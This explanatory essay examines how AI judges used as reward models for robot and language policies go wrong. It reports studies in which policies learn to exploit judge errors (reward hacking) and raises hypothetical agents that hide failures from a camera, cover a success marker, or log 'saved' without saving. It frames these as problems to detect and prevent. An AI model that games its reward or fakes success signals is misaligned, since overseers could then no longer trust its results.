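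On a simulated walking task, an unfamiliar background made the predictions noisier and more conservative. Apart from the noise, the predicted reward r̂ roughly followed a straight line in the true reward r:

r̂ = kr + b, with k > 0.

If every attempt lasts T steps, the predicted total is k times the true total plus bT. Since bT is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest true total also has the highest predicted total.

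Suppose careful insertion earns 0.8 per step and hasty insertion 0.3, or 8 and 3 over ten steps. A shifted judge with k = 0.5 and b = 0.1 gives them 0.5 and 0.25 per step, or 5 and 2.5 in total, so careful insertion still scores higher even though every score is wrong.

The argument fails when the judge's error depends on the behaviour. If the judge overrates the plug's position after hasty insertion by a further 0.3, hasty insertion scores 0.55 per step and beats careful insertion. Careful insertion still ranks higher only if this extra error is smaller than k times the true difference, here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A smaller k lowers this limit, so a shift that flattens the scores is harmless by itself but makes other errors more likely to reverse the ranking.

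A judge's random errors tend to average out over many attempts, but a policy can learn errors that follow a pattern. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) similarly found that when language models were trained against an AI judge, the errors that carried over to them were systematic rejections of correct answers.

A constant b can also change which behavior scores higher when attempts can end early. Suppose the true reward is 1 for seating the plug, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. One policy seats it in five steps, and another hovers over the socket for all 20 steps allowed. With k = 1 and b = 0.1, success scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and hovering scores 2.0. With b = −0.1, a success that takes 20 steps scores −1, while dropping the plug and ending the attempt after one step scores −0.1. The factory can avoid both problems by scoring every attempt over the same number of steps.

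Even k can matter in practice. The learning algorithm that Wang and colleagues used adds a bonus, weighted by α, for varied actions. Halving all the rewards has the same effect on the best policy as doubling α, so the policy becomes more random unless the engineers also halve α.

The table shows results for six simulated tasks with distracting video backgrounds, and for a real robot arm that had to reach a red disc. The starting policies had already trained on varied images.

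| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole balance | 303 | 860 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 376 | 510 |
| Finger spin | 151 | 193 |
| Walker stand | 849 | 904 |
| Walker walk | 377 | 560 |
| Walker run | 171 | 154 |
| Reaching with a real arm | 52% success | 68% success |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward errors on walker run were too large to be useful. They may be right, but the loss is small compared with the variation between runs. On the real arm, one policy succeeded in 13 of 25 attempts and the other in 17 of 25, so the difference could be luck. The gain on cartpole balance is much harder to explain as luck.

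Another test varied the intensity of distractions. Fine-tuning helped most at a fairly high intensity, where it raised average reward by about 70%. It helped less at low intensities, where the original policy already worked well, and at the highest, where the predicted rewards were less accurate. Wang and colleagues leave open how to detect when the rewards are inaccurate enough to do harm.

Engineers can partly check this before training. They can plot the judge's score against the true reward for labelled attempts from the new environment, with a different colour for each kind of behaviour. If all the colours follow one rising line, the linear argument is plausible. If the points for unlatched plugs sit well above the line, training may favour that behaviour.

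### Success can rise while one kind of failure grows

Sometimes a bad reward is easy to detect by measuring true success. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained a policy on an untuned VLM's verdicts in a simulated nut-assembly task, the reward rose throughout training, but the policy never completed the task.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that such a measurement would miss. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of several. Before training, it succeeded 17% of the time and opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time. The researchers then trained it on scores from ROBOMETER or RoboReward, or on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

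| Source of the reward | Change in success, in points | Change in wrong-drawer failures, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ROBOMETER | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Results on a real arm were similar to those in simulation. In 120 trials of each policy, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% for the original policy, 24% after training with ROBOMETER and 10% after training with the simulator's record. Training with either reward raised the success rate, so an engineer who tracked only success would have approved the policies trained with ROBOMETER.

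ROBOMETER would also have done well on an ordinary accuracy test. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. The rate was 54% for wrong-drawer failures, which is close to guessing, but these made up only about 17% of the failures. The rate for the other failures was about 91%, which kept the overall average high (0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85).

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this penalty makes each attempt more or less common according to

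new frequency ∝ old frequency × e^(J/β).

A smaller β means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. The invented example below applies the formula to the factory, assuming that all attempts of the same kind get the same score.

| Outcome | Judge's score | Before training | 1/β = 3 | 1/β = 10 | 1/β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latched | 0.90 | 20% | 57% | 77% | 96% |
| Flush but unlatched | 0.85 | 10% | 25% | 23% | 4% |
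| Crooked | 0.10 | 70% | 18% | 0.1% | 0% |

Although this judge ranks every latched plug above every unlatched one, the share of flush but unlatched plugs more than doubles at first. Their share grows because the judge scores them far above crooked plugs, the most common outcome before training.

If the judge instead gives latched plugs 0.85 and flush but unlatched ones 0.90, success rises from 20% to 51% at 1/β = 3 and 55% at 1/β = 10, but falls to 14% at 1/β = 50, where 86% of the plugs are flush but unlatched. An early improvement therefore doesn't show that further training is safe.

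The formula suggests a check to run before training. Engineers collect attempts by the starting policy, label them and compare the average score of a suspect failure with that of the attempts it could replace. If the failure scores higher, training will probably make it more common. Luo and colleagues' predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions before training. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, the rate at which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%, as predicted. In two others, where they had predicted no increase, the rate fell to zero.

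The check used 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. But it only works if engineers think of the failure in advance and the starting policy produces some examples of it.

Luo and colleagues removed the problem in simulation by returning every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and re-rendering the scene before the judge scored it. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit. This would not help with an unlatched plug, because the plug is named in the instruction.

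ROBOMETER's own training recipe, which lets the judge end attempts, had the same weakness. The robot receives a small penalty at each step, and the attempt ends as a success when the judge's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In one test, this happened in 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of real successes, so the penalties stopped more often for failures than for successes.

Other robot judges also give credit for work that only looks right. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), which argues for more data on robot failures, compared three of them with human evaluators on videos of real robots. The judges ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as people 72% to 77% of the time for pick-and-place tasks, but only 52% to 62% of the time for tool use. Guessing would score 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three judges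 still gave it high rewards. Tian and colleagues did not train a policy against these judges, so their results show where a policy could get undeserved reward, but not whether it would learn to do so.

### Language judges and changing answers

Experiments on text separate a change in the task from a change in what the agent does, which usually happen together in robotics. In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small reward model, trained on English text, that chose the better of two summaries. They translated the prompts, the answers or both into French, Spanish and German. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

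| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompt | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar answers hurt the judge's performance more than unfamiliar prompts did, and the answers are what changes as a policy learns. LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted and deleted random words. Slight changes to the answers reduced accuracy faster than confidence, which made the judge overconfident. Heavy changes reduced confidence too. A policy that changes gradually may therefore spend much of its training where the judge's confidence is most misleading. Today's judges are much larger and multilingual, so the exact figures probably don't apply to them.

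A judge can also become less accurate when the agent it oversees is replaced, even if nobody trains the new agent against the judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a maths problem. They divided the models that wrote the answers into a weaker, mostly older group, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and a stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers for all nine combinations of base model and training method.

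Part of that drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. A better measure of ageing compares two judges on the same new answers, one trained on old answers and the other on new ones. Training on new answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the updated judges remained about as good on old answers as the judges they replaced. For two of the three base models, continuing to train an old judge on new answers worked nearly as well as training a new one from scratch. This supports adding the latest policy's attempts to the judge's training data each time the factory replaces the policy.

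A policy trained directly against a judge can find errors that barely affect the judge's score on an accuracy test. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small language model on maths problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. They compared two related judges, which scored 97.9% and 93.3% on an ordinary accuracy test. On hard problems, the policy learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in only one.

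The more accurate judge was more likely to accept certain empty answers that the policy was already producing. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often the starting policy produced each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only 6 of those runs.

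The researchers had taught the starting policy to produce some bad answers. Without this preparation, they found no exploitation within 300 training steps. So the experiment shows which flaw a policy is likely to exploit first, but not how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where real successes are rare. A wrongly accepted answer therefore stands out from the rest of its group, and the training method reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy problems. A factory whose policy succeeds 10% of the time is in a similar position if it uses the same kind of training. A rule blocking the first exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps in the two runs where the researchers tried it.

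### Measuring real outcomes during training

To notice these problems, the factory needs a measurement of true success that is never used in the reward. A worker or a force gauge could tug a random sample of plugs at regular intervals. If the results became part of the reward, the policy would train against the tug test as well.

A second AI judge is a weaker check. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* points out that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it, partly because the models share errors.

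Lyu and colleagues' monitoring is a useful model for a stopping rule. Every 10 training steps, they gave the policy 100 problems twice and compared the judge's verdicts with a correctness check that the policy never saw. They recorded exploitation when the rate of one kind of wrong answer that the judge accepted was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses related measures for models that work with images, including the gap between the reward and a trusted assessment.

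Suppose 10% of the plugs the judge accepts are unlatched when training begins. At each checkpoint, the factory tugs 100 randomly chosen accepted plugs and stops training if 20 or more come loose. If the true share stays at 10%, only about one check in 500 will stop training. If the share has risen to 30%, a single check will stop training about 99% of the time. The factory should also tug some rejected plugs to see whether the judge is rejecting latched ones, and count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

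When the rule stops training, engineers can return to the last good checkpoint, label the new failures and repair the judge. Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point is not enough, because it reduces the damage without correcting the reward. In *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures increased with that distance at every checkpoint.

Each repair also needs fresh test cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers tuned it on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 cases its agreement was 51.9%.

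### Allowing the judge to abstain

If the gripper blocks the camera, a judge that must answer yes or no has to guess. None of the judges tested on RRM-Bench-1K had a way to report that it couldn't see enough. Liang and colleagues recommend a separate output for insufficient evidence, so that a low score means only that the attempt went badly. The closest existing feature they found is in a judge called ProgressLM. It marks a question as unanswerable when the attempt doesn't match a reference demonstration, which is a different problem from not seeing enough.

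When the judge supplies rewards, the training program also needs a rule for attempts on which the judge abstains because it can't assess them. Discarding these attempts discourages visible failures but not hidden ones, so the policy may drift towards hiding its failures, for example by leaving the gripper in front of the latch. Giving them a reward of zero removes the advantage of hiding a failure but also punishes successes that the camera missed. The safest choice is to send these attempts to a tug test and base the reward on the result. If there are too many to test, giving them zero is better than discarding them, and a high abstention rate is a reason to move the camera.

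### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A judge can also abstain when an input looks unlike its training data. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector that uses only the two scores, L₀ and L₁, that the reward model gives to a pair of answers:

energy = −log(e^L₀ + e^L₁).

The detector treats a pair of answers as unfamiliar when its energy is high, which happens when both scores are low. It ranked translated examples as less familiar than English ones about 73% of the time when only the answers were translated, 63% when only the prompts were, and 77% when both were. This performance is too weak to rely on. With a threshold that kept one type of detection error at 5%, the other type was about 71% for translated answers.

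Using this detector during training creates a deeper problem, because a policy that learns to earn high scores also lowers the energy, which makes its attempts look more familiar even if the scores are wrong. A detector that compares images or text with the judge's training data, without using the reward, would avoid this particular problem.

Any detector of this kind will still flag attempts for being unfamiliar, even when they are correct, so it may flag a better way of inserting the plug and miss a flush but unlatched plug that looks ordinary. Engineers can use the detector to choose extra attempts for people to label, but they still need the random sample to find mistakes that look familiar.

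### Conformal thresholds and changing environments

*Conformal prediction* is a way to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose the factory wants its judge to accept at most 5% of failed attempts. Engineers collect 99 failures, sort the judge's scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the 95th score. The judge accepts only attempts that score above the threshold.

If the next failure comes from the same source as those 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, or less if there are ties. This holds no matter how poor the judge is, but a poor judge will need such a high threshold that it also rejects most successes.

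The guarantee depends on the failures coming from the same source. In the earlier example, 20% of the old policy's failures were flush but unlatched, and the rest were crooked. If the threshold rejected all the crooked plugs but accepted a quarter of the unlatched ones, it would accept 5% of all failures. Under the later policy, 90% of failures were flush but unlatched, so the same threshold would accept 22.5% of all failures, even though the judge, the camera and the latch had not changed.

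A new camera or workbench can break the guarantee in the same way, by changing the judge's scores. Collecting only successful attempts in the new environment can't restore the guarantee, because successes don't show how highly the judge scores failures. Tian and colleagues make a similar point about reward models that learn only from good behaviour.

Recent work on failure alarms shows that recalibration can help in practice. SAFE, an earlier method, estimates the risk of failure from the internal activations of a robot's policy and raises an alarm when that risk crosses a threshold. It sets the threshold from successful attempts, which limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that it will catch any given share of failures. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added attempts with distracting objects, changed backgrounds and reworded instructions to both the detector's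 training data and the data for setting its threshold.

The table gives F1 scores for three robot policies, one of them tested both in simulation and on a real robot. F1 combines the share of failures the alarm catches with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Policy | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
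| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four tests, but on the real robot running π0 its F1 score of 0.54 was lower than that of an alarm that always predicts failure. Such an alarm would be useless in a factory because it would stop every attempt, and its F1 is high partly because about 58% of the attempts in this test failed. SAFECAST's scores are also averages over nine thresholds, including some that an engineer would not choose. Even so, an F1 of 0.54 is weak for an alarm that has to protect equipment.

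The researchers also trained a detector in simulation and set its threshold using varied attempts on the real robot. This worked better than using only their smaller set of real attempts for both steps. A factory with few real failures could try the same approach.

Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that SAFECAST does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. SAFECAST also assumes a fixed policy, but training changes the policy's internal activations and the ways it fails. The factory would therefore have to freeze each version it wants to use, collect new attempts with that version, and set the threshold again.

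## Changing the environment to suit the judge

Engineers can also change the agent's environment instead of the judge, so that the judge can more easily tell the agent's successes from its failures. The textures in MountainCar probably changed only what the judge saw, but rearranging a workplace can also change what the agent does, which tasks it attempts, and what the people around it have to do.

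The connector factory could print a stripe on each plug that disappears into the socket when the plug is fully inserted. It could bolt down a fixture that holds every socket at the same angle, give every bench the same layout and kind of lamp, or stop giving the robot connectors whose latches are hard to see. An office could redesign its software too, for instance by having a booking system log each saved change so that a judge no longer has to infer it from screenshots. Engineers could also test their policies in a simulated copy of the workplace instead of judging them in the real one.

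In the earlier notation, the lamps and the stripe mainly change P(O | S), which describes how events are recorded. The fixture changes P(S), which describes the events themselves, because a robot fails less often and in different ways when the socket is always at the same angle. After such a change, the judge's accuracy may rise because the records are clearer or because the cases are easier, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

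### Why factories do this already

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, pointed out in the Financial Times that car manufacturers build artificial environments around industrial robots to make sure they succeed, rather than sending them out into the world to build cars. A factory that already clamps its parts, paints its floors and fixes its lamps in place to suit the robots can reasonably make a few more changes to help the judge.

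Some changes also supply evidence that no picture contains. A switch inside the socket that closes only when the latch catches would remove the 4 errors per 100 attempts that were unavoidable with the overhead camera. A one-line rule could read the switch, and the judge could check what the switch can't detect, such as whether the robot chose the right socket. Software can expose evidence too. The simple rule in the customer-service study worked only because the system recorded what the agent had changed.

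### Floridi's account of enveloping

In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, uses *enveloping* more broadly to mean fitting the world to a machine's limits. A dishwasher comes with its envelope, the closed box it works in. Factory buildings are larger envelopes, "carefully tailored around their artificial inhabitants". Floridi argues that enveloping has spread well beyond factories, and that driverless vehicles were having less trouble because their surroundings suited them better, not because the vehicles had become intelligent.

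The essay also warns that people may end up adjusting to their machines because that is the best, or only, way to make things work. Floridi calls the burden on people "anthropological costs". The essay recommends rejecting the worst distortions and knowingly tolerating others, especially those that matter little or are temporary.

Floridi (2019), in *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, describes enveloping, or adapting an environment to AI, as turning an activity into a game like chess. He expects AI to excel wherever that is possible. The rules of chess generate every legal move, so AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games against itself without studying any human games. The rules of football only restrict kicking a ball, which people could do before the rules existed. Nobody knows the exact rules that govern how brain tumours grow. When an activity can't be turned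 into a game like chess, engineers have only a more or less reliable model of it.

A simulated connector is much like chess, because the program's code determines everything that can happen to it. The comparison fits a real connector less well, because its latch wears and bends in ways that engineers know only approximately.

One objection is that engineers can't build an envelope without knowing the machine's limits. They can look up a robot arm's reach in its manual, but they have to test a pretrained judge on labelled examples to learn which latches it will misread. The results may change with the next version of the judge.

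Another objection is that Floridi assumed in his 2011 essay that machines could do little outside an arranged setting. Today's judges can often handle scenes that nobody arranged, as their FailBench scores on simulated recordings suggest. Changes that only make a scene look more familiar will therefore probably lose their value as judges improve, but a switch on a hidden latch will remain useful.

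### Moving the test into a reconstructed simulation

*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the real workplace with a simulated scene, built from a recording of a real robot, in which other policies can attempt the same task. Gemini marks the robot and the relevant objects in one frame, and another model builds a three-dimensional shape for each object. The system finds the camera's position by adjusting its estimate until a rendering of the robot matches the video. Gemini also estimates each object's mass and friction, and an image model fills in the background behind the objects.

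The researchers built about 100 scenes and tested six robot policies in them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the progress in each frame of an attempt, and the attempt's score was the mean over the last 30% of frames. Separately, paid volunteers watched pairs of attempts at the same task and chose the better one, making 8,749 comparisons. The judge and the volunteers ranked the six policies in the same order, which had a 1 in 720 chance of happening at random.

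That agreement is good evidence that the judge can rank policies from simulated attempts. But we can learn little from it about real robots, because the volunteers watched simulated videos too. If Gemini set a carrot's friction too high, the volunteers and the judge could agree that a grasp succeeded when it would have slipped in reality.

The judge's prompt also listed the positions of the objects and which of them were touching, which a real bench would not provide. Jangir and colleagues found that the judge's scores matched human scores more closely with such information than with images alone.

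To compare with reality, they recreated one task, putting a carrot on a plate, and ran three of the policies on it. Two succeeded both in simulation and on the real robot, and the third failed in both. This is encouraging, but three policies on one task can't establish that the rankings carry over to reality. The researchers say a fuller comparison would require recreating the exact scenes of many old recordings, which is very difficult.

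Replacing real trials with generated video has a stronger result. *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* (2026) presents WorldArena, which generates video of each attempt and has a VLM judge score it against a rubric. Across eight policies and 4,188 generated attempts, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real trials. Even with only eight policies, the 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 0.998. However, the correlation is between averages, so it doesn't show how often single verdicts are right. It also doesn't show whether the scores match true success rates, since a system that reported half of every policy's true rate would still have a correlation of 1.

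Neither result helps the connector factory much yet. Jangir and colleagues say current simulators still struggle to model tasks such as inserting a charger into a socket.

### Scoring better by making the cases easier

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning its readers' tastes, or by changing who reads and what they like until their clicks are easy to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) named the second route *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a change can be welcome. For example, an effective collision alarm makes collisions rarer, as its designers intended.

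Krueger and colleagues built two small tests to find out when a learner will change its environment to lower its loss. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and its loss is the squared error. For any single step, the best prediction is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step, and so perfectly predictable. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's usual variance, σ², from the expected error at the next step. This lowers the total loss over time if σ² is above 0.25, although it always raises the expected loss on the current step.

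The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains the agent half a point immediately and loses it a full point at the next step. The agent is set to care only about its immediate reward, so it should defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because it has then learned to improve its own future circumstances.

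Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. They often failed under population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimised only its current step, but the selection process favoured those that had made their own situations easier. Larger populations and more frequent selection led to more failures. A simple method called Q-learning also failed in three of five runs without selection, so selection was not the only cause.

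In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, and it also made readers' interests drift faster and further. A stronger training method can therefore increase a recommender's effect on readers under the same performance measure. The experiment doesn't show how strong this effect is on real people, because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change readers.

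Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so a learner that makes its environment easier leaves the benefit to the next learner. In the small tests, this reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels, although one combination of settings still produced up to 20% cooperation. It did not work well in the news service, and they conclude that such cases need other remedies.

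A pretrained judge with fixed weights doesn't learn during use, so it can't arrive at the unwanted solution by itself. But if a factory tries ten bench layouts and keeps the one on which the judge agrees best with the labels, it will tend to select a layout with easy cases, even if nobody intends to cheat. This is an inference from the experiments, which involved no engineers or benches. Scoring the judge on layouts that another team chose would be roughly equivalent to context swapping, but it would not help if both teams had removed the same difficult connectors.

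### Stable is not the same as good

Suppose the judge often wrongly rejects black connectors. To avoid the false alarms, the factory switches to white ones and then retrains the judge on recent recordings. The judge now does well on everything it sees, so further retraining changes nothing.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when that model is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z. The *performative risk* is the average loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

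PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that θ* brings about:

θ* minimises, over θ, the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ*).

This definition keeps the cases fixed at D(θ*), so stability does not depend on the cases that a different model would have produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the cases change little enough when the model changes. They also show that a stable model is close to the best one when the change in the cases is small relative to how sharply the loss curves.

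Otherwise the stable model can be far from the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the stable model is the worst possible. To fill in numbers, suppose a model has one setting θ between −1 and 1, using it makes every case equal to z = 0.75θ, and its loss is −θz + ½θ². For a fixed z, the best setting is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0, where retraining no longer changes it. Each retraining lowers the loss on the existing cases, but using the retrained model changes the cases. On the new cases, the loss is −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ², which rises from −0.25 at the start to 0 at the stable point, the highest value it can take.

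Minimising the performative risk directly is not a safe goal for a judge either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias grows with the forecast. If the coin would land heads 70% of the time without a forecast, and the forecast has a fairly strong effect, the stable model predicts 77% and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The model with the lowest risk predicts 90%, but the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time. The exaggerated forecast lowers the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170 because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

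Checking the judge's calibration would not reveal the problem. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data while their predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. Likewise, once the factory's judge has driven the black connectors off the line, its probabilities could be correct for every plug it sees.

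### Five risks

The altered environment may no longer represent the original. In tests by Jangir and colleagues, every policy scored substantially higher in four scenes from an older benchmark, SIMPLER, than in 70 scenes reconstructed from the recordings that SIMPLER was designed to resemble. The policies also did worse when the researchers changed the background, so a plain backdrop that helps the judge could change the robot's performance as well. It is an inference that engineers will create such gaps by arranging scenes for a judge. The risk mostly disappears if the change is permanent and covers the whole site, because the robot then works in the altered environment.

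A judge may rely on an added cue alone, and an agent may learn to fake that cue. Once the factory prints its stripe, the judge may accept any plug whose stripe is hidden, and a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to cover the stripe with the gripper. In software, an agent might write "saved" in the log without saving anything. Researchers have observed judges accepting false claims of success and policies exploiting a judge's mistakes (reward hacking), but the risk of agents faking a physical marker this way is inferred. The best protection is a cue that success itself produces and the agent can't reach, such as the switch behind the latch. Engineers can also test the judge by showing it unlatched plugs with the stripe hidden and counting how many it accepts.

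Tasks that the judge can't assess reliably may be dropped without anyone noticing. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on 70 types of connector and 60% of the time on another 30, or 84.5% overall if all types are equally common. Dropping the 30 types raises its score to 95%, although its verdicts are no better. RobotArena ∞ leaves out fine insertion tasks and policies that use wrist cameras, but because of its simulator and reconstruction method, not its judge. In the simulated news service, the audience typically shrank to a single type of reader. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, warns that methods for reaching stability may implicitly favour models with less varied data. So researchers have observed narrowing, but the claim that real sites may narrow their tasks to suit a judge is an inference. A factory may reasonably give the 30 types to people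 instead, as long as it still counts them when it reports what the judge can do.

Changing the environment to suit the judge may make more work for people. If a technician has to turn each plug towards the camera and move both hands out of view, and this takes four seconds, 3,000 plugs take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The judge's accuracy figures would not include that time. Floridi argues for this risk in general but gives no measurements, so for AI judges it is inferred, though it seems likely. Some changes also help people, such as better lamps, which make latches easier for everyone to see. The factory should time the work and consult the people who do it, both before and after the change.

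The last risk is that the site becomes tied to one version of the judge. Engineers who adjust lamps and markers until a particular model does well may be fitting the site to that model's quirks, and the provider can update or withdraw the model. Cropping has shown this dependence on a small scale, since rectangles drawn by Gemini raised Gemini's accuracy on SimplerEnv but not Gemma's. Extending this result to physical sites is an inference. Engineers can easily check a change by testing it with a second judge from another developer, because a change that helps both is less likely to depend on either. Contact switches and plain written logs are safer still, because any later judge or a simple rule can use them.

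### Testing a change before adopting it

The factory needs to measure the judge and the policies separately, in both the original and the altered environment.

1. Decide whether the change will be permanent wherever the robot works or will exist only on a test bench. A permanent change has to improve the work, while a test bench has to predict it.
2. Fix the judge's version, prompt and threshold. Choose at least two policies, including one that works differently from the policy in use.
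3. Run every policy in both environments during the same days, with tasks drawn at random from the full original list. Otherwise a new batch of plugs could look like an effect of the change.
4. Label the outcomes with a test that the change can't influence, such as a tug on each plug. A cue that the judge can see should not also supply the labels.
5. Compare success recall and fail recall between the environments, overall and for each kind of failure.
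6. Compare the true success rates and the order of the policies.
7. Repeat the judging with false cues and with a second judge, and record the tasks dropped and the time people spent.

If the change is only for testing, the engineers should adopt it if it makes the judge more accurate and doesn't change how the policies rank. If the ranking changes, the bench is measuring something else, even if the judge is more accurate. If the change is permanent, the true success rate on the altered line matters most. The engineers should repeat the test after any training in the altered environment, because the new policy may have learned to depend on the change.

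### A better judge and a worse policy

Suppose the factory builds a test bench with bright lamps and a rigid fixture for the socket. On the real line, cables pull the socket slightly out of position. Policy A, which is currently in use, feels its way in, while policy B pushes straight in quickly. Engineers run each policy 200 times on both the bench and the line, and tug every plug. All the numbers here are invented.

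| | Line, A | Line, B | Bench, A | Bench, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 45% | 70% | 80% |
| Success rate the judge reports | 66% | 57% | 68% | 77% |
| Judge's agreement with the tug test | 82% | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Success recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fail recall | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

On the bench, agreement is 95% and the judge correctly reports that B beats A. But if the factory relied on the bench results alone and replaced A with B on the line, real success would fall from 60% to 45%. Each success rate has a margin of error of about 7 points or less, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

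The rise in fail recall is misleading too. On the line, 60% of failures are flush but unlatched plugs, and the judge catches half of them. The rest are crooked plugs, and it catches them all. Its fail recall is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. On the bench, the fixture prevents most of the flush but unlatched plugs, so they make up only 10% of failures. The judge still catches half of them, but its fail recall rises to 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 because more of the failures are easy to catch. The bench attempts include only ten flush but unlatched plugs, so the engineers would have to stage more to be sure that the lamps had not helped.

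The same table supports a different decision if the factory can install the fixture on the line. Policy B would then succeed about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for A today, provided the fixture holds the socket as firmly there as on the bench. Only 2 of the 154 plugs that the judge accepted from B on the bench were unlatched. That share would rise if the fixture stopped preventing this failure, because the judge would still miss half of the unlatched plugs.
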